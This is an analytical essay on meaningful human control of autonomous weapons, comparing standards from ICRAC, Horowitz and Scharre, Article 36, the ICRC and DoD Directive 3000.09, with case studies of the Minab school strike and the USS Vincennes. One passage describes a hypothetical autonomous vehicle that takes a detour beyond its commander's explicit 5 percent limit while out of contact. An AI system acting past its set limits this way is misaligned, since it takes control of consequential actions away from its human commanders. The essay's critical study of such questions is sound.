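How much this repetition matters depends on what meaningful human control is for, which Horowitz and Scharre decline to decide. Some people treat it as a guide to designing and using weapons so that soldiers can obey existing law. For them the repetition is harmless and even useful, because engineers can learn from it that the display must give operators the facts on which a lawful decision depends. A program that proposed a building as a target without giving any reason would not meet that requirement. Others treat meaningful human control as a separate requirement, so that a weapon could comply with every existing rule and still be illegal.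 They get very little from the second component, because it only requires operators to know enough to follow the existing rules.

The 2015 paper's standard of "enough" information gives neither group a threshold. Trabucco imagines a display that gives a 95 percent chance that a target is hostile, and suggests that an operator might respond differently if it stressed the 5 percent chance of a mistake. Both displays contain the same information, and nothing in the paper helps anyone decide whether it is enough. ICRAC's requirement of "full" awareness is definite, but almost nobody could meet it. "Enough" leaves the decision to the commander at the time, and perhaps to a court afterwards. This does postpone the question, but there may be no alternative for a rule that has to cover both a rifleman and a submarine captain.

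The evidence behind the components is also thin. Horowitz and Scharre assert that operators in every kind of engagement they survey have sufficient information and clearly understand their weapons, but they offer no measurements. The Patriot, a defensive system of the kind they list, counts against this claim. It shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and Scharre had written a year before this paper that incomplete human understanding of how the system worked was a major factor. Either those crews lacked meaningful human control, or the components describe how armies are supposed to use weapons, which can differ from how they actually use them.

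### Which decision counts

Horowitz and Scharre leave open the level of command at which people must exercise control. For example, before a squad enters a building, a senior commander has set the rules of engagement and a local commander has approved the mission. Inside, each soldier decides whether to fire. Horowitz and Scharre regard all of these decisions as meaningful, and add that engineers might also exercise control through a weapon's design. The NGO Article 36 had insisted on control over each individual attack, while allowing that one attack might include several targets. Horowitz and Scharre ask why control should be required at that level, and how the choice of level affects accountability, moral responsibility and controllability. If setting the rules of engagement were enough, almost any autonomous weapon would meet the standard, because someone always sets those rules.

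Trabucco would look for control throughout a weapon's life, from design through campaign planning to the engagement itself. In her fictional example, an AI-enabled Reaper drone finds enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area, predicts that they will reach a residential area within 15 seconds, and requests permission to strike. While the operator is still deliberating, the drone fires one second before the predicted deadline and kills six noncombatants. Trabucco thinks that people who ask only about the operator's control are asking the wrong question, since a campaign planner had authorised the drone to strike in remote areas and designers had made it able to. Her criticism is fair, because whoever allowed the drone to fire without an answer made the most important decision. But neither the planner nor the designers weighed this particular attack, and Trabucco does not claim that control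 at the various stages adds up to meaningful control of the whole.

Horowitz and Scharre also leave open whether meaningful human control is the right concept. In its April 2015 *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, CNAS presented the components as an account of how people control non-autonomous weapons. It took no position on whether the concept was useful or whether the CCW should adopt it.

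### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US government has had a counterpart to these proposals since November 2012, when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09. The current version, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Its central rule is that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must leave the people who command and operate them room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not define "appropriate". "Judgment" is also a looser word than "control", because someone can exercise judgment in launching a weapon and then have no power over it.

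The technical rules are more concrete. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, or else break off or obtain further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the display readily and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. For AI, the Department of Defense also requires "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behave in unintended ways. This partly meets ICRAC's call for an abort capability, but it does not require a means of halting every attack. The directive sets no minimum time for deliberation and does not require full awareness of the target area.

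Much of the directive's force comes from its approval process. Three senior officials, among them the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before the military fields it. Supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or vehicles against sudden attack are exempt if they target only objects, so weapons that have been in service for decades do not need the extra review. The directive does not cover mines. By the time of the 2023 revision, Horowitz was running the Pentagon office responsible for emerging capabilities. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that he called the revision "not a major policy change" and said the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon.

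Other official standards also use the word "appropriate". The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the phrases "appropriate human oversight" from a British defence publication and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from NATO principles. "Appropriate" has the same weakness as "enough", though officials approving a particular weapon must at least decide what it means in that case.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the American directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, dates the order to 5 June 2026 and notes that the directive had never been on a fixed revision cycle before. The memorandum criticises earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and calls for faster adoption of AI. It also calls for AI to be controllable,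 meaning that people can monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", but it does not repeat the phrase about human judgment. The deadline passed in early September, but as of early December 2026 the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, which would leave the 2023 version in force.

Congress may write part of the policy into law. A Senate committee approved rules on autonomous weapons in mid-2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The news outlet NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the defence bill would write some of the directive's testing protocols into law and make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill would also require human judgment, again without defining it.

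Commentators have argued more about the directive's definitions, which determine what gets reviewed. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours updating them. CSIS would go further and treat a whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The directive could then cover software that recommends targets, even where a person formally makes each choice.

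### From control to command

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) responds differently, by giving up the word "control". It starts from the problem that autonomous systems may act too fast, too slowly or in numbers too large for anyone to follow attentively. People cannot speed up careful reasoning, as Sharkey also argued. Sharkey concluded that the weapon has to wait for the person, whereas Devitt suggests that the person should do the reasoning beforehand.

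Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive in which patients record what doctors should do if they can no longer decide for themselves. It would set out what an autonomous system may do in foreseeable circumstances and make named people responsible for it. These people would first get to know the system through trials, exercises and simulations, which would be slowed down for fast weapons and sped up for slow ones such as long-range undersea craft. Devitt does not set specific legal limits, and leaves open whether such systems can be predictable enough.

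The proposal would ensure time to deliberate and give investigators a document to examine afterwards. But a commander would be signing on behalf of strangers, unlike a patient, who accepts risks to his or her own body. ICRAC's point about surprise also applies, since nobody can write instructions for unforeseen circumstances.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a different idea, based on mission command. In this tradition, which goes back to the Prussian army, a commander explains an operation's purpose and intended result, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues want machines to operate in the same way. They object that "control" assumes simple machines and micromanagement, relies on communications that an enemy can jam, and gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive. Accountability would rest more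 on the whole unit's training, doctrine and controls, and less on one person's ability to intervene.

They concede that mission command applies only imperfectly to machines. It depends on mutual trust, and a machine cannot trust anyone, so a commander can at most have confidence in how the machine will behave. How well a machine can understand the commander's intent and show initiative depends on the context.

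The main example Hepworth and colleagues give is an unarmed, uncrewed vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander has told it to put concealment before speed, and to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7 percent detour, and the vehicle's message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues regard this as the initiative expected of a human subordinate, and few people would complain about an ambulance that behaved this way. An armed vehicle that did the same would have exceeded an explicit limit while out of contact, based on a program's estimate of what its commander wanted. Directive 3000.09 would require a weapon to break off an engagement if it could not complete it within its limits and could not reach its operator.

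## The standard of control over a weapon's effects

The NGO Article 36 and the ICRC judge human control by what a weapon does in a particular attack. People must be able to anticipate, direct and limit its effects, but they don't have to steer or watch the weapon at every moment. An artillery crew can meet this standard without seeing the target or being able to recall the shell, because the crew chose where the shell would land and knows roughly what it will destroy.

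This approach avoids both faults that Horowitz and Scharre found in ICRAC's conditions. It does not condemn most weapons that armies already use, and it identifies what users lose when the weapon picks the target. Judging control this way also depends less on knowing what an operator was thinking. An investigator can hardly establish whether a tired pilot really made a decision, but can check a weapon's settings to see how large an area its user let it search, and for how long.

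### From a particular object to a particular area

In 2013, Article 36 set out three requirements for meaningful human control: adequate information, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. Information is the most important of the three. It includes the reason for suggesting any specific object as a target and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects.

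Article 36 insisted that people control each attack. One attack may include several target objects, but control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each "require specific timely consideration" of the target, the context and the likely effects. A salvo against a column of tanks could count as a single attack. If a weapon hits one tank at a bridge and another in a village three hours later, a person should have considered the strike in the village separately.

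A weapon that searches for its own targets cannot meet the information requirement literally, because nobody has suggested a specific target when it is activated. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo for CCW delegates, discussed one such weapon already on the market, the SMArt 155 sensor-fused artillery munition. A commander positions its search area shortly before launch. Its sensors then search for a signature such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first object that matches.

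The commander chooses the area but not the object, and knows that the search will be short. The memo argued that if the area is small and fixed and the time window brief, the commander should be able to say at any moment what else the weapon might hit. Knowing everything in the area thus takes the place of knowing the one object, and the commander can apply the law and, if necessary, suspend or cancel the attack.

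### Weapons aimed at a "what"

Richard Moyes's *Target profiles* (Article 36, 2019) distinguishes between applying force to a "where and when" and applying it to a "what". When people use guns, artillery shells or bombs, they work out where the target will be and when, and decide that force should land there and then, though the intelligence may be wrong or the shell may miss. Autonomous weapons apply force to a "what" described by a target profile, and a sensor reading later determines the specific object, place and moment.

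A profile never matches the intended targets exactly. An anti-personnel mine might explode under anything that presses on it with more than 10 kg, and an anti-vehicle mine under anything above 150 kg. The second profile is narrower because fewer things are that heavy, but it still includes a farmer's lorry. The 2013 memo noted that a tractor or a school bus could match a heat profile meant for armoured vehicles. Designers can narrow a profile further, but the weapon may then miss real targets. The cruder the profile, the more strictly the user has to limit where and when the weapon operates.

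The user therefore has to know everything that fits the weapon's target profile, including unintended targets. Suppose a commander attacks armoured vehicles with a weapon that homes in on engine heat. If the commander does not realise that civilian engines also fit the profile, any estimate of civilian harm will be unreliable.

### What each limit replaces

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) worked out what human control would require in practice. Under their test, the user must have "reasonable certainty about the effects" of the weapon in the place where it will operate, and must exercise judgement and intent in the use of force. They sort the practical measures into controls on the weapon, on its surroundings, and on how people and the machine interact. At a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, experts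 applied these measures to fictional cases on land, at sea and in the air. No single combination suited every case, and where one measure was weak the others had to be stronger.

The ICRC's December 2025 position paper recommends similar measures as binding rules. Each measure partly serves a purpose that ICRAC assigns to awareness, deliberation or an abort capability.

Limiting the type of target a weapon can strike replaces part of the deliberation. ICRAC wants a person to consider the nature of each target before attacking it. If a weapon can strike only warships, somebody has made that judgment for all warships before launch. This works only if the judgment stays true until the strike, as it does for an enemy warship but not for a house that soldiers may leave. Article 36 pointed out in its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* that limiting the type of target also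 reduces the number of civilian objects that fit the weapon's target profile.

The user of an autonomous weapon does not know where it will strike, so he or she must know the surroundings of every place it could. A small area makes this achievable. Militaries can also keep civilians out of the area, with exclusion zones at sea and in the air or with barriers and warnings on land. The ICRC would go further and allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. That would remove most of the need to deliberate about incidental harm, because there would be hardly any.

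Short operating times address ICRAC's demand that the commander notice changes since the planning stage, because less will have changed. A time limit is also a crude substitute for an abort capability. It stops the weapon at a set moment but cannot stop it earlier if a bus comes into view.

A cap on the number of engagements limits how often a weapon can repeat a mistake before someone checks the results. In that respect, it too substitutes for the ability to abort. It also restores some deliberation, because after the last permitted strike a person has to decide whether to send another weapon.

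None of these limits helps much if the weapon behaves in ways its user cannot foresee. Predictability means that the user knows how the weapon will respond to what its sensors detect, even without seeing it, and how darkness, bad weather or an enemy decoy would affect those sensors. The ICRC would prohibit weapons whose effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain, and compares using them to "blind firing". It expects the ban to cover many weapons that rely on machine learning, and some swarms. Boulanin and colleagues concede that complete predictability is impossible, because engineers cannot foresee every situation, so "reasonable certainty" is the most anyone can ask.

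The ICRC asks for human supervision with the ability to intervene "to the maximum extent feasible", which is a weaker form of ICRAC's demand for the power to abort. Where this is not feasible, the ICRC would accept a weapon that destroys or neutralises itself. Boulanin and colleagues think that people need to supervise an autonomous weapon in all but the most static and predictable settings, but warn that people are bad at it, because their attention wanders and an idle supervisor may not grasp a crisis in time.

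Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke's formula for the number of people needed to run robots safely is one for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. A swarm of 20 vehicles with one payload each would need 41 people, which removes much of the reason for having a swarm. An enemy may also jam the link between the supervisor and the weapon. Limits on area, time and number can still work when the link is down, which is probably the best practical argument for the effects standard.

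### Two strikes in a 5 km square

A weapon might be designed to circle over a square 5 km on each side, strike only radars, make at most two engagements and switch itself off after 20 minutes. If it works as designed, its user knows at activation that it will hit at most two objects, within those 25 square kilometres and those 20 minutes. The user also knows the size of the warhead and, with proper training, which radar signals the weapon responds to, which matters because airports and weather stations have radars too.

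Suppose reconnaissance has found six military radars in the square, one of them beside a clinic. The weapon may strike none of them, any one or any two, which makes 22 possible outcomes, and the user does not know which will occur or when. The ICRC requires the user to make sure that every possible strike would be lawful, so the user has to examine all six sites. The cap of two engagements limits the total damage but does not reduce the number of sites to examine, because the weapon could strike any of the six.

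The user must assess a strike on the radar beside the clinic as if the weapon were certain to hit the radar. If the expected harm would be excessive, the user can move the square, program a no-strike zone around the clinic or choose another weapon. If the strikes are part of a coordinated attack on an air-defence system, the ICRC accepts that the user may assess the military advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. The treaty rules that the ICRC wants would make this calculation unnecessary, because they would prohibit any use of the weapon in that square while the clinic is there.

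The user also cannot know who will be near a radar when the weapon strikes it. Buildings and fixed radars stay where they are over 20 minutes, but a car travelling at 60 km/h covers 20 km, four times the width of the square. A family well outside the area at activation could be driving past a radar at the moment of impact.

Suppose a seventh radar, mounted on a truck, enters the square in the tenth minute and parks outside a block of flats. It fits the profile, but the user does not know about it. Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the duty to verify a target under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I applies to the actual object selected for attack. On this account, verification involves gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the object legally and establishing which individual object it is. Nobody can complete all these steps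 at activation, because the weapon has not yet found its target. The same problem affects proportionality, since a person can weigh the harm from an attack only after establishing what it is directed at.

The ICRC's answer, that the user can judge all possible strikes in advance, is convincing for the six known radars but fails for the seventh, which no person has checked. Sari's argument does not necessarily lead back to ICRAC's position, because the machine might carry out some elements of verification, but the ICRC insists that people cannot delegate the legal judgement.

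### No human targets, and only military objects

The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Both limits would apply however small the area and however short the period.

The case for the ban is that a person's legal status can change within seconds and often depends on intentions. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to help the enemy is a lawful target while doing so, but one who steals them for profit is not. A soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor like one about to shoulder it. Armies also disagree on how to signal surrender, since Canada and the United States treat a white flag as an offer to talk, while Belgium and France treat it as surrender. A swarm that could not recognise surrender or serious wounds might leave no survivors, and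 the law forbids fighting on that basis.

ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine. It also warns that police forces, armed groups and criminals might acquire such weapons. Article 36 supports a ban too, partly because it believes reducing people to sensor readings is an affront to human dignity.

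The ban would stop anyone from using people as the target profile, but attacks on objects would still kill people. A weapon that recognises only a tank cannot detect that the crew is climbing out with raised hands. The ICRC's argument about surrender therefore also applies to some of the objects that the ICRC would still allow autonomous weapons to attack. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledged that the ethical concerns could extend to military vehicles, aircraft and buildings with people inside.

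The restriction to objects that are military by nature excludes targets whose status depends on how people use them. The ICRC says that a merchant ship is unlikely to set off a weapon tuned to a type of enemy submarine, but that a weapon meant for utility trucks taken over by soldiers could easily hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

This rule would be stricter than the one for pilots and gunners, who may lawfully attack a hotel while troops are using it. The ICRC presents its restrictions as additions to existing law and acknowledges that states disagree about how much the law already requires. In August 2026 it complained that the CCW expert group's latest draft contained neither the ban nor the restriction. Destroying even a tank must still bring a definite military advantage, and destroying one that its crew abandoned last week may bring none, although the tank still fits the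 target profile.

### How large is too large

The ICRC's position paper gives no figures for its limits. In practice, the designers, legal reviewers and rules of engagement would set outer bounds, and the commander who activates the weapon would choose the area and duration of its operation. The commander has a mission to complete and usually a reason to want a larger area. "Reasonable certainty" leaves about as much to the commander's judgement as "enough" information does in Horowitz and Scharre's standard.

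It does at least lead to questions that an outsider can ask, such as what else in that square could set the weapon off and how the commander knows. The example of the seventh radar suggests, as a working rule, that an area is too large or a period too long if an object that fits the profile, or civilians near one, could plausibly arrive without anybody noticing in time to stop the strike. A weapon might satisfy this rule for hours at sea, far from shipping lanes, but might fail it within minutes in a town.

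States could instead write numerical limits into a treaty, as they did in the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each submunition detects and engages a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself. A limit on the number of engagements is easy to write because it means the same thing everywhere. Limits on area and time are harder to write, since a 5 km square may contain one farm or a hundred thousand people. Boulanin and colleagues thought it might be "difficult, and perhaps counterproductive" to define human control in technical detail, and preferred limits on types of weapon and circumstances of use. A fixed maximum could also become the normal setting, whatever the surroundings.

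Article 36 warned in 2013 that claims of better sensors and programming would lead armies to let weapons operate over ever wider areas for longer periods. A standard concerned only with effects would rule this out if the claims were false, but it would offer little reason to object if a weapon could strike only lawful targets across a whole province for a week. ICRAC would still object because nobody had deliberated about each target. Article 36 would also object because it insists on control over individual attacks, but that objection depends on where one attack ends and the next begins, which states have not settled.

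The history of landmines gives some reason to doubt that limits on use will be enough. In 1996 states agreed on rules for fencing and monitoring minefields and for limiting how long some mines could remain active. The following year most of them decided that such precautions were inadequate for anti-personnel mines and banned those, but not anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC wants states to treat autonomous weapons similarly, banning some and limiting the use of others.

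## What soldiers and commanders know about the target when they fire

Each proposed standard requires someone to know certain things before a weapon strikes. ICRAC asks for "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", Horowitz and Scharre ask for enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and the ICRC asks for knowledge of everything in the area that could set the weapon off. People firing ordinary weapons lack full awareness in different ways, and the type of information they lack matters as much as the amount.

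### Three kinds of awareness

The usual account of situational awareness, by the engineer Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting how it will change in the near future. Each level depends on the one before, since a person must notice a vehicle before they can understand what it is doing.

"Full" awareness would mean something different at each level. At the level of perception, it would mean detecting every person, vehicle and object in the target area, including anyone sheltering in a cellar. A ship's crew on an empty sea can come close to that, but soldiers attacking a town cannot.

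Full understanding of a scene would mean knowing what all the people and things in it are doing there. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, retells a story from Paul Scharre's time with a sniper team in Afghanistan. A little girl herding goats circled the team and radioed its position to the Taliban. The soldiers understood more about the scene than her legal status, and they did not shoot her, though the law might have allowed it.

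ICRAC asks that the commander be able to "perceive and react to" changes since the planning stage, which means continuing to watch. Watching is easier than full projection, which would require knowing the future, but it is possible only for someone who can still see the target.

A more generous reading would limit "full" to the facts that could make the attack unlawful or wrong. That is a sensible aim, but a commander cannot tell whether any of those facts are missing, because there may be some that nobody thought to look for.

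Other writers ask for less. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish describe six dimensions of control that a NATO research team developed. Three concern knowledge, and each is a matter of degree. People need "sufficient situation understanding" to make an informed choice, enough understanding of the system to judge the source and quality of its information, and the ability to predict how it will behave.

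Two of these three dimensions concern the machine, which ICRAC's 2014 conditions did not mention. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) also begins with knowledge of the weapon, and lists ignorance of the system and lack of situational awareness as ways control fails. ICRAC partly filled the gap in its conditions in 2024 by adding training.

### Four attackers compared

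An infantryman entering a room has up-to-date information, because he sees the people in front of him and his bullet arrives before any of them can take a step. He may not know who is behind the wall, which a bullet can pass through. His greatest difficulty is understanding what he sees in a fraction of a second, since a man reaching into his jacket for a pistol looks much the same as one reaching for an identity card.

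An artillery crew often cannot see its target. An observer on a hill, or a drone operator, watches the target and sends its coordinates. Other soldiers calculate how to aim, and the crew loads and fires. The observer may know that the lorries at a crossroads belong to the enemy but not how widely the shells will scatter at that range, while the crew may know the scatter but not whose lorries they are. If the observer sends a wrong digit, the crew may have no way of noticing.

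A pilot firing at an aircraft beyond visual range usually has nearly current information about its position, altitude and speed. Identifying the aircraft can be much harder. The pilot infers its identity from radio signals, the way it flies and other people's reports.

How much a pilot needs to know about a ground target depends on who else has assessed it. Horowitz and Scharre note that in a planned strike on a fixed target, others have already approved the attack and the pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers to find the target. When a pilot supports troops, a controller on the ground may direct the strike and carry the main responsibility. If a threat appears suddenly, the pilot may have to decide alone.

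The crew launching a cruise missile at a planned target may know very little about the target, because they need only the missile's instructions and a launch time. Analysts can spend weeks studying a building's layout, purpose and neighbours beforehand, but their pictures may be days or years old and reveal little about who will be inside.

None of these attackers has full awareness. The infantryman and the pilot struggle mainly to understand what they perceive, the artillery crew relies on an observer to see the target, and the missile crew relies on old information. But in each case somebody has chosen a particular object, person or place to attack, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon that searches for targets has not.

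### How quickly knowledge goes stale

A target can have moved no farther than its speed multiplied by the time since someone last observed it. The table assumes that someone watched the target until the moment of firing.

| Attack | Time to impact | Person walking at 5 km/h | Truck at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle shot | 0.4 seconds | 0.6 m | 6 m |
| Artillery shell | 60 seconds | 83 m | 830 m |
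| Cruise missile flying 800 km at 880 km/h | About 55 minutes | 4.5 km | 45 km |

Since the target could have gone in any direction, the area where it might be grows with the square of the time. For the person on foot, that area is about 2 hectares when the shell lands and 65 square kilometres when the cruise missile lands. For the truck, it is roughly 6,500 square kilometres when the missile lands.

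The delay between seeing a target and hitting it hardly matters for finding a bridge, which will still be where the picture showed it, and planners can take their time assessing what destroying it would achieve. But a commander who launches a cruise missile at a man seen crossing a yard is in effect attacking the yard, because the man could be kilometres away by the time the missile lands. Bystanders move too. A bus 40 km away at launch could be on the bridge at impact, so planners have to estimate the danger from usual patterns, such as how much traffic crosses at three in the morning.

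These distances are upper limits, and most people move less. A sentry, for example, stays near his post. A missile with its own sensor may also have information less than a second old when it strikes, even if the person who launched it last saw the target an hour earlier. Devitt argues that systems able to reason about a target faster than a person have a "timely knowledge advantage", which is a reason to consider their use ethically justified. The argument is good for perception, but a sensor that finds where the truck has gone may not reveal that refugees have climbed into the back.

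Devitt also observes that, for most of history, people have regarded such changes between launch and impact as terrible but not immoral if the attackers acted on the best knowledge they had. This defence applies when the bus arrives after launch, but not when the attackers could easily have had better information before they fired.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile struck an elementary school in Minab. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, put the death toll at 175 or more and attributed the strike to a "targeting error". Experts thought a video of the attack appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile, according to The Times of Israel's *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated data*.

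The school had not moved, so the displacement formula gives zero, but the site's use had changed. It had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dated the separate entrances to mid-2015 or soon after, and noted an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. If the planners thought the building was still part of the base, their information was about ten years out of date, and the missile's flight time made no difference to the error.

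Three sources told CNN that before the Minab school strike, the Pentagon's target-development software carried repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An official quoted by the broadcaster KEYT described failures going back years and involving several layers. In September, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) summarised Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's internal inquiry, which blamed outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI.

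This strike could have been avoided without full awareness. Checking a recent satellite photograph would probably have been enough. The case therefore supports a firm duty to verify targets, which Article 57 of Additional Protocol I already contains, more than it supports ICRAC's stricter wording.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's radar had followed the airliner almost from take-off, so old information does not explain the shootdown. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered.

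The tapes recorded an ordinary flight. The Airbus had taken off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both civilian and military aircraft used. It climbed steadily inside its assigned air route, a little over 3 nautical miles from the centre line, and had reached nearly 13,000 feet when the ship fired. The Airbus transmitted a Mode III identification code throughout, which airliners use but military aircraft can also send.

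The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. The mistake began with the identification supervisor, who selected the plane on his console as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The marker on his screen moved with the plane, but his code reader stayed pointed at the airfield. The reader picked up a Mode II code that the crew associated with F-14s, and Fogarty thought this code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor reported a possible F-14, and another crew member put that label on the large display.

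The error about altitude is harder to explain. The captain received correct figures until the plane was about 15 nautical miles away. The tactical information coordinator then began reporting that it was descending, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. His own display would have shown it climbing. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have confused range with altitude, or that his listeners mistook the ranges he called out for altitudes. Ranges of 11, 10 and then 9 miles could sound like a descent from 11,000 to 9,000 feet.

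One supervisor also misremembered the plane's altitude, recalling that it had been at 7,800 feet. According to the tapes, it was at that height 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell into the sea.

Captain William Rogers did not check the aircraft's altitude himself. He was fighting small Iranian gunboats with one of his guns jammed, and the large displays could not show live altitude. He relied on his senior air-warfare officer, who passed on reports of a descent without looking at the readout in front of him. Another officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the warning, and nobody else disputed the F-14 label.

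Two crew members on the USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, recalled that they had thought the plane was a regular airline flight and had told a superior, who did not remember hearing this. The captain of the Sides did not consider the plane a threat.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this one fact would have settled the matter, since the plane was still approaching from an airfield with military aircraft, it had not answered warnings, and Rogers had very little time.

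### Whether a chain can replace the commander

ICRAC's 2014 text requires "a human commander (or operator)" to have full awareness. If that means one person, most artillery fire fails the requirement, because the observer and the crew each know only part of what matters. Horowitz and Scharre let several people each hold part of the knowledge. Boardman and McNeish similarly describe people in a chain of command who use a wider view of the operation to decide where, when and how to use a system, and set limits on it in advance. There is no good reason to insist on a single person, since an observer and a gun crew together can know more than either alone.

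A chain of people helps only if the right fact reaches someone who can act on it. On the Vincennes, the air-warfare officer's console showed the correct altitude, and someone on another ship, which Captain Rogers had just been told to command, had correctly identified the aircraft. At Minab, the warnings were reportedly in the targeting software.

A chain can also make a mistake look better supported than it is. Three other people on the Vincennes backed the coordinator's claim that the plane was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. The error also reached Crowe himself, who had initially told the public that the plane was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty found all three statements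 wrong.

Devitt uses a test of knowledge from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A soldier knows that someone is a civilian only if the soldier would not have believed it had the person been a fighter, so being right by luck does not count as knowledge. The Vincennes crew failed this test about the plane's altitude, because they kept believing it was descending while the readouts showed it climbing. The planners at Minab seem to have failed it too, since their old intelligence would have looked the same whether or not the school was there.

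By this test, a chain can stand in for ICRAC's single commander if a relevant change at the target would change what the person firing believes, or at least what that person does. For example, if an observer sees children enter a field, the observer must have a working radio and somebody at the guns must be listening. Armies could check this in exercises by driving a school bus into the target area and seeing whether the news reaches the crew in time. They couldn't check for "full awareness" in a comparable way, because nobody can list everything there is to know.

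Once somebody activates an autonomous weapon, a change at the target can alter the attack only if the weapon's software or a person who is still watching responds to it. If children enter the field and the weapon recognises only tanks, the software will not respond to them.

### Several weapons and one supervisor

Awareness becomes harder to maintain when one person supervises several weapons. Boardman and McNeish warn that there may be more systems than people can supervise, and that the information may become too complex to process. They suggest that people may then only be able to exercise control in advance, but they do not estimate how many systems are too many.

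Suppose an operator watches ten video feeds in turn for six seconds each. Each feed then goes unwatched for 54 seconds at a time. By the displacement formula, a pedestrian can walk roughly 75 m in that time, almost as far as during the flight of an artillery shell, even though all ten feeds are live. Adding a second operator and splitting the feeds equally cuts the gap to 24 seconds and the distance to roughly 33 m.

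Software could monitor the other feeds, but it also misidentifies things. In 2024, Bloomberg published Pentagon data on Maven, an American military system that identifies objects in imagery. According to the data, which Air Force Times cites, Maven was right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

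These figures suggest that human understanding, on which ICRAC relies heavily, has a substantial error rate. They are old by the standards of AI, and newer software is probably better. They also do not measure how often misidentification leads to a wrongful strike. Many errors are harmless, such as mistaking one type of army lorry for another, and other people may catch a mistake before anyone fires.

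### What the cases imply for each standard

ICRAC is right to worry about awareness. At Minab and over the Gulf, people apparently hit what they aimed at but were wrong about what it was. ICRAC's demand for "full" awareness is harder to defend, because it doesn't help a commander tell these attacks from lawful ones. In both cases a modest check, such as a new photograph or a glance at a readout, might have prevented the deaths.

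The planners at Minab clearly fail Horowitz and Scharre's standard, because they did not have enough information to judge the target. The Vincennes is a harder case, because the standard depends on what operators know and Rogers would probably pass. He made a conscious decision that seemed lawful given what his officers had told him. Fogarty considered most of the crew well trained, although the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator had not completed his qualification, and found that the combat system had worked as designed.

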